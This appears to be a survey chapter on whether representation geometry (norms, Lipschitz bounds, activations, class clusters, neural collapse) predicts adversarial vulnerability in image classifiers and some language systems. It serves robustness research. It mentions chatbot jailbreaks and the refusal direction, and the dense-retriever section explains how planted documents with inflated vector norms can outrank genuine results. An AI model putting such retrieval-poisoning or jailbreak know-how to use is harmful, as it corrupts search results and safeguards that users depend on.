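# Representation geometry as a predictor of adversarial vulnerability

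## Adversarial inputs, internal representations and what it means to predict

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or text, into a series of vectors, called representations, and computes its answer from them. Anyone with access to the network can measure the geometry of these vectors, including their lengths, how evenly they spread through the available space, and how much the directions for different things overlap. Networks are easy to fool. An imperceptible change to a photograph can switch a classifier's answer, and a reworded request can get a chatbot to write what its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers have tried to use the geometry of a network's representations to predict how easily it can be fooled.

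Such a measurement would be useful because the usual test of robustness is to attack the model, and a failed attack proves little. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst input.

### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model errs or breaks its rules. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reports that the classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between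 the two pictures.

Text can't be altered as finely as the pixels in an image, so the changes are coarser, such as a misspelling, a synonym or a different word order. Suppose a program classifies the film review "a slow, tender and quietly funny film" as favourable. If replacing "slow" with "unhurried" makes the program classify it as unfavourable, the new sentence is an adversarial input, because no reader would think it less favourable than the original. For chatbots, the term also covers prompts that elicit an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. The usual measure for these prompts is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result.

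"Slightly" needs a rule, and for images the rule is a perturbation budget. Write x for the original image as a list of pixel values and x′ for the altered one. The attacker may use any x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

These points form the ε-ball around x, and p determines how distance is measured. With p = 2, distance is the Euclidean length of the change. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is ε = 8/255 in the ∞-norm, which is eight steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

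Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. It can be much lower than accuracy on clean images. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table on the public leaderboard RobustBench listed a normally trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The top-ranked network scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack.

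### Gradient attacks

An attacker who has the network's weights can search the ε-ball with the same tool that trained the network. Training uses a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the correct label y, and follows the gradient of L to adjust the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues then moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

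x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Their explanation for why such a small step does so much damage is that images have many dimensions. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, then moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions tend to cancel. In the panda picture, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

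The single-step attack is fast, but it can miss the worst point because it computes the gradient only once, and the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent, an iterated attack, takes many shorter steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and returns the input to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is known, because stronger attacks produce lower scores. Mądry and colleagues, who recommended projected gradient descent, tested both attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs so that the network withstands them. The network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty.

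### Models, layers and directions

Research on geometry and robustness deals mainly with three kinds of model. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. A text encoder takes text and returns a single vector, called an embedding, which other software uses to search, compare or sort texts. A large language model takes text and returns probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by adding one token to the text and running again on the result.

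Neural networks compute in layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. The numbers at a layer are called its activations. Together they form the layer's representation, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. That space has 512 dimensions at the end of the image classifier ResNet-18 and 4,096 in the language model Llama 3 8B.

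A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and much of the field works on the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in this space. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the hypothesis as

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here h is the representation, each v is the fixed direction of one feature, such as "is in French", and each a is the strength of that feature in the input. Two texts that differ only in whether they are in French should then have representations that differ by a multiple of the French direction. There is good evidence that at least some such directions exist, because pushing activations along them changes the model's output. Projecting h onto a feature's direction measures that feature's strength, but other features interfere with the measurement unless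 the directions are at right angles. They can't all be at right angles when a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

An attack alters pixels or words, and it succeeds by moving the network's internal representation to a point where the remaining layers compute a different answer. The distance to that point and the degree to which the early layers magnify a small change are geometric properties of the network, so measuring them might help predict how vulnerable it is to attack.

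### Which model, which input, what kind of attack

The word "predict" covers several claims in this literature, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Most often, the claim is that a single number computed for each network can separate vulnerable networks from robust ones. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested 17 such measures on them. They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how often the measure and the outcome put a pair of networks in the same order. Their outcome was the gap between robustness on the training images and robustness on unseen ones. This is a narrower target than robust accuracy, because a network that fails equally on both sets has no gap.

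A measure may instead identify fragile inputs, which can be done exactly for a linear classifier that decides by the sign of wᵀx + b. The worst change within an ∞-norm budget of ε shifts this value by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. An input is therefore open to attack once ε exceeds |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₁, and safe below that. For deep networks, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) notes that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general. Any practical estimate of an input's safety margin is therefore an approximation.

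Stevinson and colleagues predicted the form of a successful attack. They used only the weights of a classifier's final layer to compute how a push from one class towards another should raise or lower the scores of all the other classes. Then they attacked the network and measured how the altered pixels changed those scores. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.89 in CIFAR-10 classifiers whose last representation they had compressed to two dimensions, and 0.16 in those with ten dimensions. Even a perfect prediction of this kind would not show how often the attack will succeed.

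### Forecast, description and cause

Prediction requires measuring before the attack. Measurements on attacked inputs describe the attack, and by then one could just count the errors. A measure can also look much more predictive on attacked inputs than on clean ones. Kim and colleagues tested several measures, including a margin, which is roughly the correct class's lead in the network's probabilities. Its rank correlation with the robustness gap was 0.24 on clean training images and 0.79 on attacked ones.

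Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, followed iterated attacks step by step on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The loss rose similarly, and the gradient's direction was similarly steady, in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first error did distinguish these networks, but that number is itself a finer measure of robustness.

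Geometry may predict vulnerability correctly without causing it. A third factor, such as the training method, can shape both, in which case changing the geometry would not make the network any less vulnerable. The only way to settle this is to alter the geometry, keep everything else as steady as possible and attack the network again. In a toy network, Stevinson and colleagues widened the middle layer until every class could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and none of 1,000 attacks then succeeded.

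In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) argued that attacks work mainly because different classes lie close together in representation space. They trained networks to keep the classes apart and reported 46.7% robustness on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench lists their defence at 0.28%. The two figures may come from different variants of the network, but such a large gap makes it doubtful that separating the classes produced the reported robustness.

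### Recurring traps

Because training a network is expensive, many correlations are based on only a handful of models. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) contrasts this with a comparison of eight ImageNet models that had the opposite result. A correlation can also depend on which models are grouped together. Kim and colleagues found that the thickness of a network's decision boundary tracked the robustness gap well among networks with the same standard form of adversarial training, but hardly at all when they pooled several training methods.

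*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists many explanations that researchers have given for adversarial vulnerability, including the shape of decision boundaries, near-linear behaviour, large singular values in the weight matrices, and large or noisy Jacobians (tables of how each output responds to each input). With so many candidates, some will fit the data by chance. In a study of five models, a meaningless measure has a 1 in 60 chance of ranking them perfectly, forwards or backwards. With 20 unrelated meaningless measures, the chance that at least one does so is about 29%. Using more models helps but doesn't guarantee that any measure will prove reliable. Across their 1,344 networks, Kim and colleagues found no measure that held steady as the training set-up varied. Research on ordinary generalization (accuracy on new clean data) has the same problem, and *Position*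 (2025) recommends checking whether a measure varies widely under small changes to training that don't affect performance.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested more than 50 defended models with one fixed set of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case, and by more than 10% for 13 models. Some defences had only made the original attacks fail to find adversarial inputs that existed. For example, a network with very large output scores can have a gradient that rounds to zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient attack no direction to follow, even though the scale of the scores doesn't affect the network's decisions. A study that correlates representation geometry with published robust accuracies inherits such errors.

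Attacks with the same nominal budget can still differ greatly in strength. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, ran two attacks with the same nominal ε on an undefended network that reads handwritten digits. One lowered its accuracy by 23.2 points and the other by 5.5. The stronger attack moved every pixel by ε, while the weaker one did so only where the gradient was largest. Among their 48 small networks, the defence that scored best against its own training attack was also the one whose representations moved furthest under attack. The weakness of that training attack explains much of the contradiction.

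A geometric measure may correlate with adversarial vulnerability only because it correlates with ordinary test error. Gilmer and colleagues proved that error and vulnerability are linked in the task of distinguishing points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a slightly larger one, in n dimensions. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This limit holds whatever the model's internal structure. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10, and cutting the rate to one in a million only doubles that limit. On this task, any geometric quantity that rose and fell with test error would therefore predict vulnerability without adding any information beyond the error rate.

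The relationship between clean accuracy and robustness is less clear for photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust networks tend to do worse on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture, so clean accuracy can confound comparisons in either direction. The same problem affects the compressed classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten. They repeated the experiment with a different architecture whose accuracy varied less, and the overlap between class directions still grew as the number of dimensions fell.

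Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. Whether a model refuses depends partly on a single direction in its activations, called the refusal direction, which separates its average activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. Can the geometry of that direction predict which models an attacker will get past, with which prompts and in which languages?

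## The size of weights, gradients and embeddings

Size is the easiest geometric property to measure. A network's weights, the gradients of its loss and the vectors it computes all have a length, or norm. Even in the simplest classifier, large weights do not necessarily make the model easy to fool, although they can magnify small changes to its input.

### Doubling the weights of a linear classifier

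For a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of the score s = w·x + b, the safety margin under a Euclidean budget is the distance from the input x to the decision boundary, where s = 0:

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5 gives the input x = (1, 0.75) a score of 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. Since ‖w‖ is 5, the distance from x to the decision boundary is 0.2. Doubling w and b raises the score to 2 and ‖w‖ to 10, so the distance is still 0.2. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is w, so it doubles too. Yet the new classifier gives the same answer as the old one on every input, and the same altered inputs fool it. The raw norm of the weights therefore can't predict fragility by itself.

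The gradient of the loss has the same weakness, though less obviously. If the correct answer is "positive" and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient has length ‖w‖/(1 + eˢ). In the example, doubling w and b reduces this length from 1.34 to 1.19, and multiplying them by 100 instead reduces it to about 10⁻⁴¹. For an input on the wrong side of the boundary, with s = −1, doubling them raises the length from 3.7 to 8.8.

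Dividing the score by the length of its gradient removes the effect of its scale. The result is the exact distance to the decision boundary for a linear classifier, but only an estimate for a deep network.

### Gradients and the number of pixels

The best-known study of gradient size is by Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They start from the fact that a small change to the input alters the loss by roughly the gradient times the change. An attacker who picks the worst change within a p-norm budget of ε can therefore raise the loss by about

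ε ‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For p = 2, the second factor is the gradient's Euclidean length. For p = ∞, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Before training starts, the size of this gradient depends on the initial weights. For a unit connected to d pixels, standard initialization draws the weights at random with variance 1/d, which keeps the size of the unit's output steady as d changes. A typical weight then has magnitude 1/√d, so the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts the output by about d · ε · 1/√d = ε√d, which grows more slowly than the number of pixels.

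In a deep network, the gradient for one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Wider layers create more paths, but their initial weights are smaller, and the two effects cancel. The gradient's Euclidean length is therefore about the same for any number of pixels and any arrangement of layers. If a gradient of fixed length is spread evenly over d pixels, each entry has a magnitude of about 1/√d, and the absolute values sum to about √d. A 256 × 256 image has 64 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image, so the same change per pixel raises the loss about eight times as much.

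The proof assumes that:

- every unit is a ReLU, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and it is off half the time regardless of the weights;
- no path crosses the same layer twice;
- weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to their unit;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights entering the same unit are uncorrelated;
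- all pixels have the same pattern of connections to the output (needed only for the size of individual entries).

Freshly initialized networks come close to meeting these conditions, but trained networks don't. The theorems also leave out residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output in most modern architectures.

The evidence for trained networks is therefore experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences at various strengths. When they plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm, the networks fell almost on a single curve, whatever the defence. They also enlarged the images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but vulnerability rose and the gradient norm grew in line with √d. Adversarial training strong enough to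 flatten this growth also began to reduce accuracy.

The gradient norm can forecast adversarial vulnerability because measuring it requires only clean images. But the networks on that single curve shared an architecture, a dataset and a loss, which probably kept their scores on a similar scale. Unrelated models may have scores on different scales, which would make their gradient norms harder to compare. The measurement also depends on which images are used, because during training the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images.

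### Batch normalization and weight decay

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, disputed that vulnerability must grow with image size. The CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of each unit's values over a batch of inputs, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Galloway and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 pixels a side to 56 and 84 and trained small networks on them with and without batch normalization. They also tried weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, and tuned its strength to the image size. The table gives accuracy under an iterated attack.

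| Image width | Batch normalization | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | no | 66.7% | not given |
| 28 | yes | 22.9% | not given |
| 56 | no | 53.2% | 87.9% |
| 56 | yes | 8.6% | 66.2% |
| 84 | no | 47.6% | 87.9% |
| 84 | yes | 6.1% | 65.1% |

Without weight decay, larger images made both kinds of network more vulnerable, so batch normalization can't be the whole explanation. With weight decay, image size made almost no difference. Vulnerability therefore tends to grow with √d in unregularized networks, but a trained network's vulnerability can't be predicted from input dimension alone.

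Batch normalization greatly reduced robustness at every image size and on harder tasks. On photographs of house numbers, adding it to an eight-layer network cut accuracy under attack from 27.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.7% under an attack that could change pixels by only about 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Across four pairs of ImageNet networks, the drop was 8.5 to 11 points in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Clean accuracy rose slightly in all these cases, so ordinary test error doesn't explain the loss of robustness.

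### Do growing weights cause the damage?

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning*, proposed that normalization makes networks vulnerable by letting their weights grow. Their argument begins with scale invariance. Normalization divides out the size of a layer's output, so multiplying the layer's weights W by any positive number leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is therefore flat in the direction of W, and its gradient must be at right angles to W. An ordinary training step with learning rate η moves the weights along that gradient, so by Pythagoras' theorem

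‖W_new‖² = ‖W‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

Without weight decay, the weight norm can only increase. Weight decay shrinks it at each step, and the norm settles where the two effects balance. Sun and colleagues observed this in a 101-layer ResNet with four types of normalization. They then compared accuracy with and without weight decay under an iterated attack.

| Normalization | CIFAR-10, no decay | CIFAR-10, decay | CIFAR-100, no decay | CIFAR-100, decay |
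|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 53.8% | 60.0% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Group | 57.9% | 58.2% | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| Layer | 52.5% | 53.3% | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Weight | 50.3% | 46.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Weight decay helped in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the gains are small and the figures have no error bars. Several of the clean CIFAR-10 scores, such as 96.87% and 93.75%, are multiples of 1/32. This suggests very small test batches, in which a single image would change the score by about three percentage points.

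Even a clean result would not show that norm growth causes vulnerability. The growth depends on scale invariance, which means that a layer computes the same output whether its weights have norm 10 or norm 100, so larger weights in such a layer can't amplify an attack. They could matter indirectly, because a training step of a given length turns a longer weight vector through a smaller angle, so a growing norm acts like a falling learning rate. Weight decay reverses this, but it also shrinks layers that have no normalization and can confine representations to fewer dimensions. Any of these effects might change robustness. Isolating the norm's effect would require holding the norm fixed during training without changing anything else, which Sun and colleagues didn't do. Galloway and colleagues explained the harm from batch normalization differently. They argued that it discards information about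 how far apart inputs are, and cited earlier theory in which it makes gradients explode with depth.

Recent work on training makes the norm look even less useful as a predictor. In a small network in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank the two scale-invariant layers, whose norms matter least to the output, much more than the output layer, which is not scale-invariant. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are only approximately scale-invariant. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) attributes this to biases, residual connections, weight decay and the unnormalized last layer. The argument for steady growth also depends on the training algorithm. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that the usual account of how weight decay and growth balance doesn't apply to Muon, an optimizer used for some very large models, because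 Muon's updates aren't at right angles to the weights.

### Limits on how far a network can stretch a change

A more careful measure of a layer's size is how much it can stretch a change in its input. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. In a plain network of matrices and ReLUs, multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most Kr.

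Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept this bound low by capping the weights throughout training. They compared two small CIFAR-10 networks that both classified about 45% of clean images correctly, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attack budget grew. Shrinking the output scores would also lower the bound, but it wouldn't move the decision boundary. So if the attack was equally good at finding adversarial examples for both networks, the capped network must have learned a different boundary. However, this was a single pair of networks, and they were trained with different optimizers.

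The bound became useless on a language model with 145 million parameters. With a bound of 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. It matched the baseline only when the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. That worst case is far from what was observed on a batch of 393,000 tokens, where the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to attack only on the small image networks. For text encoders, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between average spectral norm and robustness.

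Low weight norms can also be misleading. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that a batch-normalized network's sensitivity to its input can grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix lengthens any vector. Their construction uses two nearly identical batches of inputs. One lies in a lower-dimensional subspace, while the other has a tiny component outside it. The weights only rotate the data, but the normalization after each rotation rescales every unit. With a suitable series of rotations, this rescaling enlarges the tiny component until it is as large as the rest. The first batch has no such component, so the two outputs end up far apart.

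This is a worst case, and random pairs of nearby inputs showed no such growth. Soleymani and colleagues found a related pattern in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where noise that added new directions to an image did more harm than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions. That noise was random, however, and an attacker's changes may behave differently. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Removing batch normalization from convolutional networks with controlled spectral norms made them more robust but noticeably lowered their test accuracy.

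### Large activations and robustness

Large values seem to accompany robustness in the case of massive activations, a handful of values in a representation that are orders of magnitude larger than the others. Many networks develop them. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) explain how these activations might help by applying the distance formula inside the network. A ReLU unit switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, where x is now the representation that reaches the unit. Scaling w and b together doesn't change the distance to that switching point, but enlarging x can. With the same w and b as before, raising the first entry of x from 1 to 10 increases the distance from 0.2 to 5.6. If one entry is large enough and the units' weights on the other entries don't cancel it, a small change to the input switches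 no units, so the network behaves like a linear function near that input.

During the training of image classifiers and small language models, massive activations appeared at about the same time as robustness. The same happened in Pythia 1.4B, a language model with public training checkpoints, when the attack altered its token embeddings. Because the two could rise together without being related, Fahradyan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing activations from a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. An attack left 59.4% of the model's predictions unchanged. Setting the four largest activations to zero reduced this to 2.0%, while doing the same to four random ones reduced it only to 57.3%.

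The largest activations clearly matter to the model, but zeroing them also cut its ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, and a model that has lost so much accuracy could be unstable for many reasons. The theory is also incomplete, because a linear function can still be steep, and an input far from every switching point may be close to the decision boundary. It leaves out attention and normalization, which are central to the language models in the experiments.

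### Long vectors in search

Length gives an attacker direct leverage in some search systems. A dense retriever uses a text encoder to turn queries and documents into vectors, then ranks the documents by comparing their vectors with the query's. Many systems compare them by dot product:

q·d = ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between query q and document d. A document can therefore score well by pointing in nearly the same direction as the query or simply by being long.

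Suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Document A is (0.8, 0.6), also of length 1, and its dot product with the query is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Document B is (3, 0), which has length 3 but points further from the query than A does. Its dot product is 1.8, so it ranks first. Cosine scoring divides each dot product by the lengths of both vectors. A's score stays at 0.96 and B's falls to 0.6, so A ranks first.

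With dot-product scoring, any document less than 90 degrees from the query can outscore A if its vector is long enough. At B's angle, a length above 1.6 is enough, and a document with a cosine of 0.1 would need a length above 9.6. The extra length raises the document's score for every query within 90 degrees of it, so one planted document could displace good matches for many searches. Li and colleagues link this effect, called norm inflation, to how easily planted documents fool Contriever, a retriever that uses dot products. Cosine scoring removes this advantage, but an attacker can still try to change the document's direction.

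This risk depends on how much longer a planted document's vector can be than those of its competitors, which depends on how the encoder handles unusual text and on the documents already in the collection. The average length of the vectors doesn't predict the risk, because doubling every document vector doubles every score without changing the ranking, just as doubling w and b left the linear classifier's answers unchanged.

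## Class clusters and how far an attack moves them in image classifiers

The length of a representation doesn't measure its position relative to other representations. An image classifier groups its representations into clusters, one for each class. Tight, widely separated clusters might make the classifier harder to attack, because an attack would have to move each input further to change its predicted class. That distance depends partly on the data, so it helps to begin with a dataset simple enough to allow exact answers.

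### The nearest error on a sphere

Gilmer and colleagues proved that the error rate limits the distance to the nearest error. This limit comes from the shape of high-dimensional spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point's coordinate along any axis through the centre is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, where the coordinate is zero.

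Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the sphere, and the errors form a cap around one pole. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap must extend down to a coordinate of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. A typical point near the equator is then only about 0.10 from an error, even though the pole is 1.41 away. Of all regions with a given area, a cap has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere, so scattering the errors would bring them closer on average.

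Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures to tell this sphere from one of radius 1.3. The average distance to the nearest error was always near the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. An attack that stayed on the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

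A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be so close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the sum averages the coefficients and the wrong ones cancel out. An attacker can instead move the point towards the axes whose coefficients are wrong. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial inputs.

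### Why natural images may differ

The argument about caps holds only for data that spread equally in every direction. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset vary mostly along a few directions. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical set of errors that contains every image beyond a threshold along the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contains 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the set is 6.59.

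On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3 from a digit to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues made twice as many errors, 1.4%, at an estimated average distance of 5.0. The true distance is probably somewhat smaller, because attacks can miss the nearest error, but the gap is large. A network can therefore become much harder to fool on MNIST without becoming more accurate. Errors can also be rarer and still lie closer to the digits. For example, a threshold along a direction in which the digits barely vary gives an error set that contains 0.01% of them, at an average distance of 0.084.

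Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018) argue in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* that classifiers are vulnerable because training determines their behaviour only along the surface that natural data occupy, which has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. In a linear classifier, for example, the training data don't constrain the weights in directions where the images never vary, so those weights stay essentially random. A small step off the surface can combine the effects of many of these weights and change the predicted class.

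Bortolussi and Sanguinetti's argument is informal, and they ran no experiments. It also places the vulnerability off the data surface, unlike the errors on the spheres, which lie on it. If they are right about natural images, measurements of the clusters that ordinary images form could miss the vulnerability altogether.

### Attacks on collapsed clusters

Neural collapse is the extreme case of tight clustering. It appears when training continues long after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. In the last layer before the output:

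- the representations of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean;
- the class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of the C classes;
- the output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean;
- the network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

In neural collapse, the class means form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, every pair of means is 96.4 degrees apart, and no arrangement could make all the angles larger. "Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training" first described neural collapse in 2020 and suggested that it helps networks withstand attacks.

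Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested how attacks affect class clusters in two convolutional architectures trained for 400 epochs. On CIFAR-10, random noise of about the same size as the attack barely disturbed the clusters. Ten steps of projected gradient descent with the usual budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero, and the attacked images of each class no longer formed a cluster. Grouping these images by the network's wrong predictions showed that the attack had moved them from one cluster to another. The mean representation of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the wrongly predicted class, though its length varied.

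A second attack pushed images from each class towards the next class in the list. It succeeded on every image, and the attacked representations formed a simplex close to the original, with equal angles but unequal lengths. Wide separation between clusters gave no protection because a tiny change in pixels was enough to move an image's representation from one cluster to another.

Adversarially trained networks collapsed too. Their clean and attacked training images formed two simplices that coincided, with the attacked images spread more widely around each corner. Robustness does not require a simplex that survives attack, however. Networks trained with TRADES, a robust training method that adds a penalty for giving different answers to clean and attacked versions of an image, fitted the training data equally well but formed no simplex. Their collapse measures were about ten times further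 from full collapse than those of adversarially trained networks.

Neural collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. It also appears mainly on training images. On test images, ordinary networks did not fully collapse, and robustly trained networks collapsed even less.

Su and colleagues also classified attacked images using an early layer of ordinary networks, assigning each image to the class whose mean was nearest. This was right about 40% of the time, although the full network misclassified all of these images. The attack had moved the early representations less than the later ones, but it had targeted the final output. An attack designed to fool the early-layer classifier would probably have lowered its accuracy.

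*CCAR (2026)* attributes adversarial vulnerability to the simplex itself, arguing that the simplex spreads information across all the dimensions of the representation. The paper proposes training that keeps information in separate blocks of dimensions, with regions of near-zero activity between them to absorb an attack. But as with the simplex, how much this arrangement helps depends on how far a small change to the input can move the representations.

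### Training networks to form better clusters

If a network's clusters affect its robustness, changing them during training should change how it fares under attack. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained networks one layer at a time. While a layer learns, the earlier layers stay fixed, and a temporary output layer with random weights supplies a classification loss. A second loss controls the clusters:

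|D_between / D_within − α|.

D_between is the sum of squared distances between representations of different classes, D_within is the same sum within classes, and α is a target set slightly above 1. In neural collapse, D_within shrinks to zero and the ratio grows without limit, so this training stops far short of collapse. After training each layer, the method discards that layer's temporary output layer and trains the next layer.

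Ren and colleagues tested networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Their method reached clean accuracy similar to that of ordinary training, in which all the layers learn together. Accuracy fell more slowly than with ordinary training under the single-step attack and random noise, and classifiers reading the deeper layers were the most robust. Ren and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations, in which variance falls off faster across the minor directions.

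The evidence that the clusters caused this is limited. Training one layer at a time is a large change that could affect robustness on its own. The single-step attack is also weaker than projected gradient descent. The cluster-separating defence of Mustafa and colleagues scores far lower on RobustBench than in its original tests, which is a reason to wait for stronger attacks before accepting such a result.

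Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, reports a case where better clusters improved ordinary accuracy but not accuracy under attack. The networks choose which images to have labelled, and their training penalizes a high ratio of within-class to between-class spread. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, to 73.4%. In a separate set of runs, accuracy stayed near zero under Croce and Hein's standard ensemble of attacks, with a budget of 8/255.

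Alqithami also proves that no measurement of clean clusters could have guaranteed a different outcome. The proof uses four points in a square, two from each class, with one class at a horizontal position of 0.25 and the other at 0.75. The network computes a feature that falls linearly from positive to negative between these positions, and its sign decides the class. Every point is then 0.25 from the boundary.

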